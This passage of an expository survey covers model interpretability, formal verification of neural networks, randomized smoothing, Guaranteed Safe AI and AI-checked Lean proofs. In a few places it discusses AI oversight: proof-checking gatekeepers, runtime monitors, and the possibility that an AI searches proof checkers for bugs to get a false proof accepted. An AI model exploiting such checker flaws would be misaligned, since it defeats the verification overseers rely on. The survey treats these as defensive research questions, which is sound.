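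Simple and complex models can also perform about equally well because nobody can predict the outcome well. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data from a study that had followed American families since their children's births. The teams predicted six outcomes, including the children's school grades at 15 and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers scored the predictions on data withheld from the teams and compared them with a linear or logistic regression that used four predictors. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly better than the regression.

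*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports how well the teams predicted children's grades. The teams had 12,942 facts about each child and learned from 2,121 children whose grades were known. The best entry had an R² of 0.19, where 0 is the score for predicting the average for everyone and 1 is the score for perfect prediction.

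To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues split the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people whose recorded facts are identical. No algorithm can reduce it without different facts about them. Learning error is the difference between the prediction and the true average outcome for such people, and better methods or more data can reduce it.

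They then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. He was supposed to be taking online classes in the basement that term but played video games instead. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. The survey's predictors stopped at age nine, so the models had no data on any of this.

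The interviews show that irreducible error exists, but not how much of the total it makes up. Learning error must have played a part too, since 2,121 children are very few for 12,942 facts. With a much larger sample, the complex models might have outperformed the simple one. The contest therefore shows only that complexity gained almost nothing with rich data on few people. It is also weak support for the four-predictor model, because an R² near 0.2 is a poor basis for a decision about any one child.

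### Foundation models for tables

Rudin's claim that readable models are no less accurate than opaque ones can be tested, and opaque models have improved since she made it. The newest kind of opaque model for tables is the tabular foundation model, a neural network that its developers train in advance on a vast number of mostly artificial tables. A lender gives it a table of past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and it returns a probability for each applicant. It fits nothing to the lender's data, so it doesn't even have loan-specific coefficients to read.

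*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764. The best of the older methods, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had 0.750. Foundation models had the highest AUC in 57 of the 70 test splits. In two further experiments, Baesens and colleagues included logistic regression and shrank the datasets or removed defaults from them.

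| Loans used | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of loans in default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of loans in default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

In the middle row, TabPFN-3 ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for logistic regression. A lender would care about a gap that size. At least when the simple method is a plain logistic regression, these loan datasets don't meet the condition in the rule of thumb for Rashomon sets, which is that all methods perform about equally well.

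The 33 methods in the benchmark included no additive model or optimized scorecard. In the hospital data of Caruana and colleagues, moving from logistic regression to an additive model raised the AUC by 0.014 for pneumonia and 0.031 for readmission. Insisting on a readable model therefore probably sacrifices less accuracy than the table suggests, though the benchmark can't show how much less.

Logistic regression did better at predicting the overall default rate. TabPFN-3 understated it in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while the average error for logistic regression was less than 0.1 points. This is partly because the standard way of fitting a logistic regression makes its average prediction on the training loans exactly equal to their default rate, so its average prediction on similar loans will be close. The understatement matters if a bank uses the model to decide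 how much money to set aside for losses, but not if it only ranks applicants. Baesens and colleagues note that a separate correction step, which banks often have already, can fix it.

The evidence from medicine is thinner. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that an earlier model, TabPFNv2, scored above the tree method XGBoost on diabetes data (0.844 against 0.828) but below it on two collections of intensive-care records (0.773 against 0.819, and 0.741 against 0.792). *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a benchmark in which TabPFNv2 performed poorly when a table's columns changed. In the credit study, the training and test loans came from the same datasets, so the results do not show which model would have performed best in a year like 2004.

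### What counts as readable

The models in these studies are readable in different ways. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers use "interpretable" for several properties and seldom say which one they mean. One is that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Another is that each part makes sense separately, even if there are too many parts to take in together. A third is that people understand the fitting algorithm, even if they don't understand the model it produced.

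The three-rule list for predicting arrests has the first property. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has only the second. It has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, so they show the six that contribute most to a patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk of readmission, the largest contribution came from having had 40 previous hospital stays. A doctor can check that reason, but a pattern like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among the thousands of other terms. Lipton concluded that a linear model is not automatically more interpretable than a neural network, because a linear model with thousands of obscure inputs may be harder to follow than a compact network.

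Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field. For tabular data she favours short models, arguing that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. By that standard, even the 56-term pneumonia model is too long to follow in an emergency room, though people could study it when they have more time.

### How people use a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people benefit from a readable model. They ran several experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Every participant got the same predictions, but some saw the model's calculation and others saw only its output. The number of facts the model used also varied.

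Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a clear model that used few facts were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake than people who could not. The researchers think the extra information overloaded the people who saw it.

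This finding counts against the common hope that users who see a model's reasons will catch a bad prediction on the spot. It applies less to a medical team that can spend weeks going through a model's curves before anyone uses it, as the pneumonia researchers could. The participants were ordinary people judging one case after another, which is closer to the position of a judge or loan officer with a scorecard. Such users may benefit from a readable model mostly because specialists checked it beforehand.

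### A sensible formula for the wrong target

Even specialists who read every term of a model can miss a fault in what it predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial system that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the system predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

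But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

If the system had been a scorecard, it would have given points for chronic illnesses, past hospital stays and earlier costs, and a doctor reading it would have found every sign correct. In the pneumonia data, the mismatch between the records and the model's purpose was visible because it reversed one sign. In this system, the mismatch would only have made some scores too low. The arrest scorecards carry a similar risk because they predict who will be arrested, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

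Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing how sick patients with the same score were, using measures such as the number of chronic illnesses. They needed data on the patients' health and had to decide that health was the right thing to measure, but they did not need to read the formula.

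## Proofs that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in a range

In the subprime loan predictor, the sign of one coefficient proves that a higher credit score never raises the predicted risk. A neural network has no single coefficient that would show this, but formal verification can produce proofs of this kind. A program called a verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a specification. It tries to prove that every input in the region meets the specification or to find one that doesn't, but it may run out of time before doing either.

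A proof covers every input in its region, including rare ones that no test would contain and ones that an attacker picks, while a held-out test supports a claim only about most inputs from one source. The proof doesn't assume i.i.d. data, so it stays true after a distribution shift as long as the inputs remain in the region. But it guarantees only the property in its specification. The proof about credit scores was still valid for the loans of 2004, even though the predictor got them badly wrong.

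### A network with two units

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verifier with a network that has one input, x, and two such units:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), output = a + b

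Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each quantity in turn.

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1.
2. −x also lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output a + b therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This range is correct but too wide to prove the specification. Interval arithmetic allows a and b to both be 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

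An exact solver can split the problem into cases. If x is 0 or more, b is 0, and if x is 0 or less, a is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the specification. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases.

Bound propagation instead records how each unit's limit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds the straight line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, so the output is at most 1, which we get without checking separate cases. In a deeper network, each line adds some slack, and the final limit may be too loose. The best current verifiers then split the problem in two, compute tighter limits for each half, and repeat, a procedure known as branch and bound.

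### From aircraft to image classifiers

The first landmark was a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers worried would not fit on certified aircraft hardware. To replace the table, they built 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles for its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

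Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if those encounters had been drawn at random and none had gone wrong, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was below about two in a million. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs, so they built a verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear inequalities. The verifier lets a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule, tries to repair the violation, and splits the problem into cases only after five attempts on the same unit. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

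Katz and colleagues used the verifier to prove that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They proved another property, about distant, slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but the verifier ran out of time on the other four. They also showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so some networks will probably always take impractically long to verify.

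Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN won the main track, settling 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%). The runner-up, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108. The table gives some of the winner's results.

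| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The success rates depend on which questions people submit. For the vision transformers and CIFAR-100, the proposers had removed questions that a basic method could prove. A network's size doesn't reliably show how hard its questions are. Some of the VGG16 questions let only a single pixel change, which leaves little to prove. Vision transformers, a type of network related to language models, have calculations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than those of ReLU units. The proposers had to shrink their transformers to two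 or three layers, and these networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. One such CIFAR-10 classifier in the competition gets 84% of test images right, while ordinary ones get well over 90%. For 66% of the images, a verifier can also prove that the answer stays right however the pixel values change, as long as none moves by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures are 57% and 35%.

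### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of network size because it uses only the network's outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier from an existing network. The new classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The network labels each noisy copy, and the new classifier returns the most common label.

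Suppose the network gives the most common label to a noisy copy with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB. Then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the new classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all of them. A change of size 1 could move one pixel value from 0 to 1, or shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

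The proof is based on the worst case. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If 99% of the cloud has label A, the move lowers that share most when the other 1% lies in the direction of the move, beyond a flat boundary. The share with label A then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − size/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91%, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where A can lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

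Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence limit. An unlucky draw of noise can make that limit too high, so the certificate holds only with high probability. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, pA might be slightly below 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The guarantee is statistical, but its i.i.d. assumption is safe because the computer draws the noise itself.

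On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 classified 57% of images correctly, and 37% correctly with a certified radius of at least 1. More noise gives larger radii but obscures the images, and accuracy fell to 44% with σ = 1. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network without the noise has no guarantee.

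### Scale, rounding and faulty verifiers

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while leading language models have many billions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to verify GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The aim is to show that the model's next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But its calculated limits include a safety factor, and with a smaller factor some certificates turned out to be false. Doubling the limits eliminated the false certificates in the samples tested, which is evidence that the method works but not a proof. Replacing a word would also typically change the numbers by far more than 0.002. (Other researchers try to derive proofs from an understanding of a network's mechanism.)

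Even for a small network, a proof may not hold for the version that runs on a computer, because verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a computer gives 0 for (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000, because it cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. If it does the subtraction first, it gets the right answer, 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

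Verifiers also round their calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower, and they acknowledge that their checks on the accumulated error do not guarantee a correct proof. Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both could count as right. Under the new rules, such a borderline case can't refute a proof, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some verdicts may still depend on the software that runs the network. One entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

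Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The competition generally catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the winner reported only 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most questions known to have counterexamples, so false proofs would have been hard to detect. One remedy is to make verifiers write out proofs that a separate program can check, and the organizers want to require this eventually.

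### Writing the specification

Faster computers and better verifiers may narrow those gaps, but people still have to write the specification. This was fairly easy for ACAS Xu, because the inputs are physical quantities and "directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles. Even so, one specification wrongly stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away and slower. The verifier found violations in 35 of the 36 networks checked. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which people judged acceptable on reflection.

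Nobody can write "shows a stop sign" as a formula over pixel values, so researchers instead verify local robustness, which means that the label stays the same for every image within a small distance of a particular photograph. This leaves out much of what users care about. Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, points out that these small regions around a photograph don't include rotations or shifts in colour. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust. A proof about one photograph doesn't cover others, so a claim that 66% of new images will have a certified correct answer still relies on sampling and the i.i.d. assumption.

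Language is even harder to verify. The competition's safeNLP benchmark includes two small networks, one that recognizes when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human and one that deals with medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small network classifies. To represent "every way of asking this", the proposers reworded a sentence many times and took the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The best tools settled all 1,080 verification questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not match any possible sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or any new rewording that falls outside the box.

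Users want a chatbot to have a property like "gives good advice". Whether advice is good depends on the user's circumstances, facts about the world and values that people dispute, and the words in the prompt don't determine any of these. People can specify narrower properties, such as never printing a certain password, but a chatbot could meet all of them and still give terrible advice.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

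Local robustness specifications have an unavoidable limit. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a network that reads handwritten digits. Suppose we trust its answer "2" only if all images within a fixed distance of any image that gets this answer also get it. A 2 can be turned gradually into a 7 in steps shorter than that distance. The first image gets the answer "2", so the second must too, and so on, until the network calls a clear 7 a "2". If every realistic image can be turned into every other in this way, the network must answer "2" for all of them or none.

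His main theorem does without gradual change and without a fixed distance. A behaviour is robust on an input if the system also shows it on all relevantly similar inputs, whatever "similar" means. The theorem has four premises:

- **Factivity:** if the system robustly shows a behaviour on an input, it shows that behaviour there.
- **Robustness:** whenever the system shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
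- **Countermodels:** if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, it is robustly absent on at least one. For example, no slight change to a completely black image should make it a "7".
- **Moore-closure:** if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the combined behaviour "either the system does this, or no slight change could trick it into doing this".

Together they imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no boundary. Among the inputs similar to a given one, if the system shows the behaviour on any, it shows it on all. But a classifier needs boundaries, so at least one premise must be dropped.

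Hornischer considers three definitions of robustness. The first uses the same distance for every input. It satisfies every premise and so makes trustworthy behaviour trivial, and he considers it too strong. The second lets the distance vary between inputs. It avoids triviality because it does not satisfy the Countermodels premise, but he finds it too weak, presumably because the distance can shrink to almost nothing near a boundary. He finds the third definition, which is probabilistic, the most promising, though it does not satisfy Countermodels either.

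The proofs in the competition concern only selected images, so the result doesn't undermine them, but it does rule out extending them to every input. A system could keep the answers 2 and 7 well apart by declining to answer on images halfway between the two digits, but a small change to some images would still switch it between answering and declining.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which applies formal verification to an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

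One of the competition's benchmarks is a small example of this approach. A network steers a simulated drone, and a second network, trained to approximate the drone's physics, is the world model. The specification is a stability condition, which requires a number measuring how far the drone is from its target state to change in a way that brings the drone back. Two verifiers settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs apply to a drone that moves exactly as the second network predicts, so they guarantee nothing about a real drone in a gust of wind that this network doesn't represent.

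Andrew Dickson raised the same problem on a larger scale in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that models of human bodies or societies are far too rough to support strong guarantees against dangers such as engineered diseases. Even a good model needs data about the present state of the world that nobody can collect. And a proof can't show that the machine in front of a user is the one described in the proof, so someone would have to keep inspecting the machine.

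Defenders of the framework answer that an inexact model can still be useful if it represents its own uncertainty. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes models that allow for both known and unknown probabilities, and specifications that set an upper limit on the probability of harm. Monitors would compare the model with observations while the system runs. The plan lists Dickson's last point, how to tell that a proof applies to the system in use, as an open problem. These answers are most convincing for systems such as power grids, which engineers already model well. They are less convincing for engineered diseases, where nobody knows how wide the uncertainty should be and a monitor might raise the alarm too late.

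The programme belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has £59 million in funding. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs of those guarantees. ARIA (2025) then cancelled a phase in which a dedicated team would have developed the machine learning for this, because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the same abilities. It moved the £18 million set aside for that phase to tools for writing and checking proofs.

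Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. These projects verify what AI produces instead of the AI itself. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds work on how people can write and audit them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

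## Checking a model's output instead of the model

Nobody can yet verify a network the size of a leading language model. But a user doesn't need a proof about the model if each answer comes with evidence of its correctness that a small, well-understood program can check. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. If the check succeeds, the answer is right, even if the system that produced it is opaque or faulty.

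Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors by hand took a huge amount of work, but anyone can check the multiplication with pencil and paper.

Opaque models can produce certificates too. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes how researchers used a language model to find a large cap set. A cap set is a collection of lists of digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For lists of eight digits, the largest known cap set had 496 members. The language model wrote and improved programs that generate candidates, and one program produced a set of 512. A computer can check this set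 by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of lists, working out the one list that would complete a forbidden triple, and confirming that it is not in the set. This proves that a cap set of 512 exists, but not that it is the largest possible.

### How a proof assistant works

Most mathematical claims have no certificate as simple as a multiplication, but a proof can serve as a certificate. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every step applies a fixed rule to axioms or earlier results. One such rule, modus ponens, allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". To check this step, the program only has to confirm that both premises are axioms or earlier results and that the conclusion is "B".

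*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel must check every proof. The proof can therefore come from an unreliable source. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, and mathematicians could run a checker on it.

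### What the user still has to trust

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and turn each odd number N into 3N + 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions, so anyone who put an invalid expression there could prove any statement. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof because the version used had an unrelated bug.

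In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case where an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. De Moura, who created Lean, still recommends a second checker because fooling both took two separate bugs. A second checker makes an accidental error less likely to get through, but it gives less protection if an AI searches both programs for bugs. However, Breitner has not seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

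Lean now comes with con-leche, a kernel that has its own proof of correctness. The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still introduce errors, so the developers added a version in another programming language, which uses a different compiler. A hardware fault could also produce a wrong verdict, and the remedy is to repeat the check on another machine.

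Even with a perfect checker, the user has to make sure the formal statement is the intended one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers at all, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

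The formal statement may also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. It finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof is still enough to show that the theorem is true, as long as the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but it gives no assurance about steps that someone might want to reuse from the written proof.

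### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

Human checking misses errors too. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem that classifies them places each one in a known infinite family or among 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

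*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days, produced about 43.1 million lines, and exposed many errors in the published arguments, mostly minor ones such as misprints and missing conditions. In 34 places, the Lean proof had to depart notably from the published record. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The Lean version uses a different argument.

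The Lean statement of the classification is itself hard to check. Buzzard found that about 5,600 lines of code contain the definitions it needs, including those of the 26 exceptional groups, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the code defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the list would probably lack a real simple group, which would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. This evidence is fairly strong, but the same argument doesn't apply to most statements, because they don't become unprovable when a definition is wrong.

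### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Proof assistants can also check proofs about ordinary software, and AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes, and turned each test into a statement about all inputs below a certain size. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

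EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 239 test programs covering 123 open-source libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

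For comparison, the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. It is 200,000 lines long and covers 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). However, the seL4 team proved that the code meets a detailed specification, which is a much stronger claim than that it never crashes. The two projects therefore show that proofs now take far less work, but not how much less.

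The guarantees for the 123 libraries apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip, a version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of chip, so they run machine code that the proofs don't cover. The proofs also don't rule out logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login program can accept an expired password without crashing.

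Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which property was proved. When these proofs took years, readers could assume that the researchers had chosen a property worth proving, because their reputations depended on it and other experts reviewed the work. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of formally verified software perhaps a thousandfold, which is too much for experts to review in that way.

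### Models that prove each answer

Amit and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier program. For example, when asked for the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35, the model answers 7 and adds that 7 = 2 × 91 − 5 × 35. The verifier checks that 7 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide 2 × 91 − 5 × 35, which is 7, so no common divisor can be larger than 7.

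The proof can also be interactive. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines an interactive proof as an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a classic example involving graphs, which are points joined by lines. The prover claims that two graphs differ by more than the order of their points.

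1. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its points and asks the prover which graph it was.
2. If the graphs are different, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell.
3. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no clue, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time.
4. The verifier repeats this 20 times with fresh random choices. A false claim survives with a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

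A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a tiny probability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that for self-proving models, soundness has to hold against every prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is an average over some source of questions.

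Suppose an ordinary model answers 95% of questions correctly, and a self-proving model produces a proof that its verifier accepts 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 questions, the ordinary model gets 500 wrong, and its user can't tell which. The self-proving model proves 9,000 answers, and its user can discard the 1,000 that the verifier rejects. If the questions change, the ordinary model may make many more mistakes without its user noticing. The self-proving model may prove fewer answers, but those it proves are still right.

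The verifier's check gives assurance that a particular answer is correct, which conformal prediction could not give individual patients without further assumptions about the data. This assurance rests on the verifier's ability to recognize a right answer, so it doesn't require i.i.d. data. However, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies learned ones instead. Learned verifiers would extend the method to questions for which nobody can write a checker, but without the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model acting as verifier may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones, and so claims only to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in experiments. Users of a learned verifier need a held-out test to find out how often it is wrong.

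The model that is best at finding answers may not be good at proving them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving that model unchanged and training a second one to write a checkable proof of the same answer.

### Mathematical knowledge from an opaque source

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification comes from reasoning alone, and empirical if it depends on observation. Mathematics is the usual example of a priori knowledge. Appel and Haken's 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem put this in doubt. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Their proof required a computer to check 1,834 cases, which took over a month, and nobody could repeat the work by hand.

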